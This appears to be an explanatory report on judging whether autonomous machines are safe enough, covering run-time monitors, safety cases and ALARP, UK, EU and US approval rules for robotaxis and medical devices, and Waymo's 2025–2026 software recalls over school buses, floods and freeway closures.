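Doctors who work with automated tools may lose some of the skill they would need without them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun to use software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers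 compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. Someone who only watches a machine would get even less practice than these doctors, who still did the examinations themselves when the software advised them.

Clinicians supervise insulin systems less directly, by reviewing weeks of data and adjusting the settings. At night, the wearer is often the only person available to take over, and must wake up before doing so. After a year of automatic delivery, some wearers may also be slow to work out a dose by hand. A clinic could have them practise manual mode for an occasional day, as airlines make pilots practise landing by hand.

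### Matching the measure to the missing knowledge

The best measure depends on what people don't know, and on what the machine can still measure.

| What nobody knows | Most suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How well the machine copes with a condition that people can name, such as snow | Narrower operating domain | A reliable way to detect the condition, and a way out if it begins during use |
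| How a learned component arrives at its commands | Run-time monitor | A danger that engineers can define and measure, preferably with a separate sensor |
| Whether the machine can carry on after a fault | Safe stop or simpler mode | Knowledge of the surroundings, and a state that stays safe for long enough |
| What an unusual scene means, or what people would want done | A person | Time to answer, and a machine that recognises when to ask |

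Monitors are most useful for neural networks that engineers cannot interpret, because engineers can specify a rule such as "do not hit what is in front" without knowing how the network works. Monitors are much less useful when engineers cannot specify the danger. A braking formula would not help a robotaxi recognise that a police officer's wave means "turn round", but a remote agent could tell the car, provided that it has stopped somewhere safe.

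Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A robotaxi whose monitor intervened at every junction would be useless, and each intervention adds a risk that a false reading or late braking will have consequences. The measures deal with a hazard that nobody has thought of only by luck, as when the wheel-speed check stopped the Cruise car. Engineers can improve the odds of catching such a hazard by choosing simple checks on different physical signals, such as wheel speed, sound or the weight on each wheel, because one of them may register a problem that the cameras and the main software have missed.

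## Making and judging the case that a system is safe enough

By the time a robotaxi or an insulin system is ready for release, its makers have a list of hazards, test results, and monitors and fallbacks. Someone then has to decide whether these justify using the system on public streets or on patients, and someone outside the company usually has to agree.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a written explanation of why a system is judged safe enough. Its writers make a main claim about the system, break it into smaller claims and support each of these with evidence, such as test results. They also explain why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these add up to the main one. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988.

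For example, in an invented fragment of a safety case for a robotaxi, the main claim is that the risk to road workers and everyone else is acceptable when the car meets a closed lane or street. The supporting argument is that the car either has information about the closure in advance or detects it on arrival, and then drives round it or stops and requests help.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the authors assume |
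|---|---|---|
| The car's map shows 95 per cent of closures before the car arrives | Staff visited 2,000 closures and compared them with the map | The city will keep sending its list of permits every hour |
| The car recognises at least 199 in 200 of the closures missing from its map | 600 approaches to staged roadworks without a failure | Unmapped roadworks look like the staged ones |
| A car that finds no way round stops before the first cone | Track tests of the software and its run-time monitor | The first cone marks the edge of the danger |
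| A remote agent answers within a minute | Six months of call records | Few cars ask at the same time |

The first two claims imply that the car enters a closed area by mistake at most once in 4,000 closures (1/20 × 1/200). A fleet that meets 1,000 closures a day would make this mistake at most about once every four days. The company would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, given how often such a mistake injures someone.

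The assumption in the second row could easily fail. Roadworks missing from the city's list are often emergency repairs, which may be marked by only two cones and a van. If the car misses one in ten of the unlisted roadworks, the rate becomes 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 200. The fleet would then enter a closed area five times a day, even though all the evidence in the table would still be accurate.

Real robotaxis have had trouble with road closures. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 over a software problem that could lead them into closed motorway construction zones. Some had driven past signs that closed a ramp. Three more cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The invented fragment has no claim about signs and would need one.

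A complete case is much longer. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for tracking ground traffic at airports that ran to 200 pages. Researchers like to draw safety cases as diagrams, with boxes for claims and evidence, while companies usually write them in prose, which is easier to produce but can be ambiguous and hard to search. Sivakumar and colleagues also complain that research papers on learned components rarely include a whole safety case, which leaves others little to learn from. Companies rarely publish whole cases either. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, has published the claims in its safety case but not most of the evidence for them.

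### Four tests of "acceptable"

The word "acceptable" in the main claim still needs a meaning. Suppose 40,000 robotaxis replace human drivers over 1.8 billion miles of city driving a year, with these results:

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 10 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 6 | 3 |
| Cyclists | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

If the robotaxis only have to be safer than human drivers on average, they pass. This test is easy to explain and does not demand perfection, but once the cars are safer than human drivers, it gives the company no reason to fix remaining faults, even those that are cheap to fix.

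British safety law asks for more. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a rough rule:

*take the precaution unless cost ÷ (deaths prevented × value of preventing a death) is far above 1*

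Suppose an extra sensor costs £200 per car, lasts five years and would prevent one death a year across a fleet of 40,000 cars. Fitting it to every car costs £8 million. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, close to the figure British transport officials use, the benefit is £10 million, so the company must fit the sensor even though its cars are already safer than human drivers. At £600 per car, the cost would be 2.4 times the benefit, and lawyers could argue about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

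A fixed numerical target, such as one death per 100 million miles, avoids such arguments. The robotaxis meet this target too, with 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers can design to a number, and aviation has done so successfully. But the number needs a basis, and its unit matters a great deal. The National Engineering Policy Centre gives 10⁻⁷ as the acceptable risk on the road, reasoning that adding vehicles should not affect mortality. A risk of 10⁻⁷ per mile would mean 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the American average for human drivers. At 25 miles per hour, a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean 0.4 deaths over the same distance, less than half that average.

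The fleet may fail a test that no group should be left worse off, because five cyclists die a year instead of four. This test protects people who get little benefit from the cars and never agreed to the risk. Taken literally, though, it would bar a fleet that saves nine other people for each extra cyclist who dies. Figures for small groups are also unreliable. Even if the true rate were still four deaths a year, five or more cyclists would die in about 37 per cent of years by chance.

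It seems best to use the group test to prompt engineers to investigate why cyclists are dying, and to require any fleet that is safer than human drivers to also keep its risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). People who use insulin systems both bear the risk and receive the benefit, so comparing the system with their present treatment comes closer to being enough. Even there, a good average for adults could hide harm to small children.

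All four tests also treat the risk as known. A figure of 12 deaths a year deserves more trust if it comes from billions of miles of driving than from a simulator. Rueß and Burton therefore suggest a companion to ALARP, under which developers would also have to reduce their uncertainty as far as they reasonably can. They warn that if a specification leaves out part of what people wanted, the statements in a safety case may not reflect how safe the machine is.

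### What the guidance asks for

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first appeared in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It requires a company to write a safety case and go through long lists of topics and known mistakes, either dealing with each item or explaining why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test or design. The company must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicles are in service, if a claim in the case is false. In the roadworks example, it might count how often cars enter closed areas, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

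The lists let newcomers learn from other people's accidents. But they cannot include hazards that nobody has encountered, and a company could answer every item with weak evidence, so the quality of the review depends heavily on the assessor.

AMLAS (2021), from researchers at the University of York, gives more detailed guidance for learned components. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case. The table applies these stages to the software that recognises closures.

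| AMLAS stage | What developers of the roadworks software would have to show |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the car relies on this software for, and what else could catch its errors |
| Safety requirements | How far away it must recognise a closure, and how rarely it may miss one |
| Data | That the training pictures include night, rain and fallen cones |
| Training | Why they chose this kind of network, and how they tuned it |
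| Verification | That it meets the requirements on pictures kept away from the people who trained it |
| Deployment | That it still works with the car's own cameras and computer, and that the car can cope when it is wrong |

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole car as given. York's companion guidance, SACE (2022), explains how to derive them. Its eight stages begin by describing the operating domain and the hazardous situations in it, then cover the design, possible failures and testing. One stage deals with what the machine does when it is outside that domain.

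Developers cannot determine from AMLAS or SACE how much evidence is enough. Sivakumar and colleagues found that studies proposing ways to assure learned components often do not show that a real network satisfies the claims. They add that it is hard to establish whether a network made a safe decision for the right reason. For example, a car that stops at roadworks because it recognised the orange van would pass many of the tests in the table.

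### Do safety cases confirm what their authors believe?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. Less than two years earlier, BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft that was meant to identify this kind of danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. They left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting the work without checking it properly.

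In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued more broadly that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. In a safety case they try to show that it is safe, and people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think. She also pointed out that advocates of safety cases had offered little evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

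Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to read and written by people who know the aircraft. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby went further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They have the people who write and review a case list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. Each defeater must be either answered or recorded as a remaining doubt, so that whoever approves the system knows which doubts they are accepting. The case is finished when nobody can think of a credible new doubt that would change the decision.

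Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that can tell a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is

*strength of evidence = chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false*

In the roadworks fragment, a good car might have a 99 per cent chance of passing all 600 staged approaches. If the staged sites have neat rows of cones, a car that fails at emergency repairs might have a 90 per cent chance. The ratio of the two chances is 1.1, so an assessor who began with even odds should be only 52 per cent confident that a car is good after it passes every approach. If the sites include fallen cones and lone vans, the bad car's chance might be only 10 per cent. The ratio is then 9.9, and the same result should raise the assessor's confidence to 91 per cent.

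Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might be wrong, answers much of Leveson's objection because it is close to the hazard analysis she recommends. It would also have been hard to reconcile with the Nimrod safety case, which left so many hazards open. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, who did not help. Recording doubts protects people only if the reviewers understand the machine, have time to examine it and do not depend on the goodwill of the company they are checking. Leveson's complaint about missing evidence also still applies, since nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that Assurance 2.0 prevents accidents.

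### Who has to accept a robotaxi

Britain is writing its test of "safe enough" into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that a vehicle does not count as autonomous while someone is watching the road, ready to step in immediately.

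The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, contains the draft principles for making this decision. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this standard is higher than that of the average driver. Nobody has good crash figures for careful and competent drivers, so officials cannot simply compare their crash rate with that of automated vehicles.

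The department has instead proposed ten principles about behaviour, listed in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. For example, a car should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Comparisons with human drivers should use data sufficiently representative of Great Britain, so Waymo's record in Phoenix would not be enough alone. The word "disproportionate" makes the group test softer than the literal version, and probably more workable.

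In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade association techUK welcomed the choice of behaviours over numerical targets but asked for further guidance. Officials will need this guidance because a principle such as "respond to hazards proactively" does not specify how many missed hazards are too many. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government also decided against a separate principle on explainability. The consultation closed on 9 September, and Parliament must approve the final text.

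In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot services, but they also need the consent of local transport authorities, according to Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026). Local consent can involve more than crashes. The criteria in London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) include congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services. The permit route was still unused in early September, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The cars Uber and Wayve had introduced in London had ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver.

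Separate national approvals can waste effort. According to the National Engineering Policy Centre, the British Ministry of Defence reportedly tested an Airbus drone in Australia because authorisation was hard to get at home. Britain did not recognise the results and required a new clearance, which doubled the cost. United Nations vehicle rules are meant to prevent such duplication by having the countries that apply a rule recognise one another's approvals. Since 2021 one such rule has covered cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways with a driver ready to take over. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a much wider draft that includes driverless vehicles, and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. The draft calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audit of how they manage safety, tests, and reports from use on the road.

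The United States does not take part in this mutual recognition, and its federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but contain little about how well software drives. The federal road safety agency can investigate cars and order recalls after they go on sale. States decide whether driverless cars may operate, and their rules vary widely. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and, for paid rides, from a second agency. Texas relies mainly on written statements from the company.

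California's freeway ban on Waymo shows how these tests can conflict. The company's cars passed the test of averages on city streets, but Auto Express's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that the state judged their behaviour on freeways to be an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must demonstrate that it has corrected the faults before the ban is lifted. The company then suspended freeway driving in its other American markets.

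The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small series. Officials test the vehicle and audit the manufacturer's safety management and safety argument. The EU's AI Act affects vehicles mainly through later changes to these rules, but it applies more directly to medical devices.

### Who has to accept a medical device

European law puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class for medical devices, so an independent body has to examine an insulin system's design and clinical evidence before sale. From 2 August 2028, AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices, will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements to that date.

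In the United States, the FDA has three main routes. The table follows slides that Heather Agler, a deputy director in the agency's office for surgical devices, wrote for a military health conference (Agler 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*).

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | That the new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
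| De Novo | Moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | That general rules and new special ones can control the risk; later devices can then use the 510(k) route |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence |

The FDA has moved automated insulin systems to less demanding routes of review. Medtronic's first hybrid closed loop went through premarket approval in 2016. In 2019 the FDA used the De Novo route for a control program that works with compatible pumps and sensors, and later programs of this kind have needed only 510(k) clearance. These systems are now classed as moderate risk in the United States but are in the highest risk class in Europe. The American choice is defensible, since regulators had learned a lot about these systems by 2019 and attached special rules. But showing that a device is equivalent to an older one is different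 from showing that it is safe enough, and small differences between devices can add up over several generations.

Agler warned manufacturers that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval, a stricter review, once it makes its own decisions. The new risks she listed include errors that the machine carries out before anyone can stop it, and clinicians trusting the machine over their own judgement. Devices with limited autonomy are already on the market. One surgical system she described recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep them in view.

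The FDA is considering a similar idea for generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 proposes rating the risk of such software on two scales: how independently it acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Software might also have to pass something like a clinician's examinations before a trial confirms the result. Examinations are a weaker guide to software than to doctors, because a doctor who answers correctly usually also has a lot of common sense that the examination doesn't test.

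### The FDA and surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit for review. The 50-page draft covers topics including the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's, control of the instruments' position, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Robots had been in American operating theatres since 1992, but this seems to be the first formal guidance on them from the agency's device centre, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026).

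The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It leaves out autonomous robots and those a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of the advice may be relevant to them. This is a sensible place to start, because a delay of a fifth of a second matters whether a surgeon or software gives the command. But the draft does not cover how a company should show that a robot will choose the right place to cut.

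Industry has objected even to this limited scope. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, asked the FDA in November for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups also want narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers about animal tests and simulation. Less prescriptive guidance would give companies more room to argue their own case and make the outcome depend more on the skill of the FDA's reviewers.

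The agency scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience, so that the agency can better weigh benefits against risks. Medmarc reports that the programme includes basic questions of terminology, which suggests that detailed rules are some way off. An executive order now has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching for such documents.

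Public money is already going into autonomous surgery, including up to $175.3 million over five years from a federal health research agency for projects such as robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. Until the FDA writes guidance for such machines, their makers have to ask it what evidence it would accept. Agler advised them to ask as early as possible and said a written answer usually takes 70 days.

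## Checking the system after release and after each fix

An approval is based on what a company and its regulator know at the time. Once thousands of cars or insulin pumps are in use, they operate in conditions that nobody listed beforehand, and the makers keep changing the software. Checking therefore has to continue for as long as the machine is in service, and each fix needs its own check. Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is an unusually well-documented example because American law requires manufacturers to describe their safety defects publicly.

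### What a software recall is

Robotaxis usually stay on the road during a recall and seldom go back to a workshop. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that Waymo describes a recall as a notice that it intends to fix something. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, even if it has already repaired every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes such a case from May 2025. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes, but the company had finished updating the cars in December 2024.

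| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Finished before the recall |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished before the recall, according to Waymo |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but drove on | 3,791 | Temporary restrictions only |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update finished on 29 June |
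| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 (reports differ) | Still in development |
| November 2026 | Moved off after a police officer had stopped them | 4,488 (reports differ) | Finished before the recall |

### An update that changed how the cars treated school buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA.

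Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing.

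The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and went past. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, without a police citation. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

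This is a fairly good record of detection. But 56 days passed between the first known case and the end of the repair, and the filing mentions no attempt to keep the cars away from school buses in the meantime. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo would have lost some rides at busy times, but it could have imposed this restriction without first understanding the fault.

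Waymo's explanation also does not cover every case. Atlanta's public schools had counted six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The release was dated 20 August, so the earliest cases must have had another cause. Waymo's correction included other improvements around school buses, but the filing does not describe them.

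### Why a change in one place alters behaviour in another

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by David Sculley and colleagues at Google, summed up the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned component mixes all its inputs into one result, so developers cannot improve one input without changing the influence of the others.

Suppose a program predicts whether a pedestrian will cross the road from the direction she faces and how fast she is walking. Engineers improve the measurement of direction and retrain the program, which now gives direction more weight and speed less. The predictions get better on average but worse for people who walk into the road while looking back at a friend.

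Sculley and colleagues also warned that software that depends on a model's output can go wrong when the model improves. The school-bus fault fits this description. In an invented version, the old prediction software gives a 30 per cent chance that a waiting bus is about to move off, and the planning software treats the car as an obstruction when that chance exceeds 50 per cent. The new prediction software is more accurate across all traffic but gives 60 per cent for this bus, so the car now drives on even though nobody has changed the planning software.

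Later research measured how often better models make new mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Sijie Yan and colleagues studied what they called "negative flips", cases that an old image classifier got right and its more accurate replacement gets wrong. The arithmetic shows how an average can hide them. If the old model makes 500 errors in 10,000 pictures and the new one makes 400, the new one may have corrected 250 of the old errors and added 150 of its own:

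*500 − 250 + 150 = 400*

Those 150 errors matter little if they are scattered. They matter a great deal if 40 of them are pictures of school buses.

New errors also surprise people who have learned when to trust a machine. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate program can make a person and a program perform worse together if the update introduces errors where the person expects none. For example, a wearer who knows that her insulin system handles breakfast well may stop checking after breakfast. If an update then improved dinners but worsened breakfasts, she would be unprepared for the new errors.

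To catch the side effects of a fix, developers can keep recordings of all past incidents and run each new version on them. They can also run the new version in the background of a working car, without giving it control, and compare its choices with those of the version that is driving. Both methods work best for situations that somebody already thinks are worth checking.

A company can also release an update to a few cars first, but a small group meets few rare situations. Suppose a fleet meets 200 stopped school buses a week, and 5 per cent of the cars get a new version that wrongly passes one bus in a hundred. Those cars meet about 40 buses in four weeks, and the chance that they pass none of them wrongly is

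*0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67*

So two times out of three, the company would see nothing wrong and would then send the faulty release to every car. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known case came after that.

Waymo's correction resembles a fixed rule above the learned software, since clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Engineers can retest that priority after every update, but an update may also change how well the car recognises the bus, its lights and its stop arm.

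### How many school buses make a proof

A repair needs more evidence than most people would guess. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a company that wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 needs

*n = 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000*

encounters without a violation. One violation raises the number to about 4,700. At the invented rate of 200 encounters a week, 3,000 would take 15 weeks of term time.

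A good repair can also fail this test by bad luck. The true rate after the repair would have to be about one in 30,000 for the cars to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Because each update can have side effects, a strict assessor would restart the count with every new version, so a company that releases software every few weeks might never finish the test.

A company can reuse some of the earlier evidence if it can show that an update does not affect how the cars respond to school buses. It can also replay old encounters with the new software, which takes hours instead of months. Replays show whether the software now handles the cases that exposed the fault, but they are weaker evidence about new cases, especially if engineers used the same recordings to design the repair. In its filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" before the release but does not give a number of encounters.

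Doubts soon arose about Waymo's school-bus software fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's schools knew of 20 incidents by 5 December 2025 and had issued the twentieth citation after Waymo announced that the fault was fixed. The district also provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and an official said two or three more violations followed. The NTSB began investigating further incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and another on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

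On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, but Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

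Neither statement settles the matter. The August release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the remedy, and almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, most would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.7. Even that reduction would be a poor result for an update that was supposed to remove the fault.

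Waymo's reply is stronger than it looks. The 12 citations in its filing fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. With no citations in the roughly 20 school weeks since March, the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a week, so the citation rate has probably fallen by at least 90 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the November 2025 repair was not enough and that later updates helped, though police and schools may now be less likely to issue citations, or the cars may meet fewer buses. A citation also requires a witness or a camera, so the number of violations may have fallen less.

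### Restricting first and repairing later

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but still drove in, and the flood swept it away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars off higher-speed roads with a high risk of flooding. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on the final remedy.

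The sensors detected the water, but the fault was in the car's response, so a test of how well the car detects water might have shown a good result. Testing also had to cover whether slowing down is a safe response to water of unknown depth.

Narrowing the operating domain protected people before a fix was available, but it depended on predicting where water would collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April limits did not keep all of them out.

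### The freeway closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In spring 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway sections, where crews may be working on foot. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the company's response over three months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
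| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has measures to improve how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | It begins to update the software |
| 25 June | It begins to return to freeways |
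| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the update |

Waymo said the incidents may have happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software had the wrong priorities, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. A planner has to weigh such dangers against each other, and giving one more weight gives the others relatively less. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he was going to die.

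The June update was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. These changes are all sensible, but slowing down when in doubt is perhaps the best, because it helps even when the software misidentifies what it has detected.

Deciding whether the fixes worked is harder, partly because the incidents came in clusters. Five of the six cars in Phoenix made their mistake on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Because the cars share their software, seven incidents may be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Similarly, if a hundred cars drive correctly past one well-marked closure, their company learns little about how they will handle the next one.

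Freeway closures soon caused trouble again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Even if there had been none in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October, that would have supported only the claim that incidents happen on fewer than about one day in 33. Days are also a poor unit because what matters is how many closures the cars pass. That number had probably grown, since Waymo enlarged its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and added freeways in Austin in September, according to CBS News.

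On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department's spokesman cited "recurring incursions" and the similar incidents of 18 May, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo stressed that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

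After a fix, a company should have to show that the hazard has become rare, whatever its causes. Waymo's June update may have removed the causes the company had found, and the autumn incidents may have had new ones. That distinction would matter to the engineers, but a road crew faces the same danger whatever made a car come through the cones. California's condition comes close to this standard. Waymo has to give evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the department will consider lifting the ban.

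The department has not published how many closures the cars must handle correctly. By the same rule as for school buses, Waymo would need evidence from 3,000 different closures to claim fewer than one wrong entry in 1,000. It can collect some of that evidence with employees behind the wheel, who can brake if the car is about to enter a closed lane. The company should count each of these interventions as a failure.

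### Two more recalls in November

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a problem for which Waymo had no final remedy yet. The other covers junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand.

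Reports differ on the number of vehicles involved. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats another report's figure of 3,871. That figure matches the June filing, so somebody probably copied it from the wrong recall. This small error would distort any estimate of incidents per car.

The recall about hand signals followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that may describe the same crash. In that report, a Waymo car moving at 8 miles per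 hour was in a collision in Austin that month, at a junction where police were directing traffic. No injuries were reported.

The car seems to have treated the officer's order as expired once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related weakness in 2018, when its software discarded a woman's past positions each time it reclassified her. The whole industry could have learned from that investigation that software must keep information about what it can no longer observe. But that lesson is broad, and engineers still have to work out all the information a car should keep and for how long.

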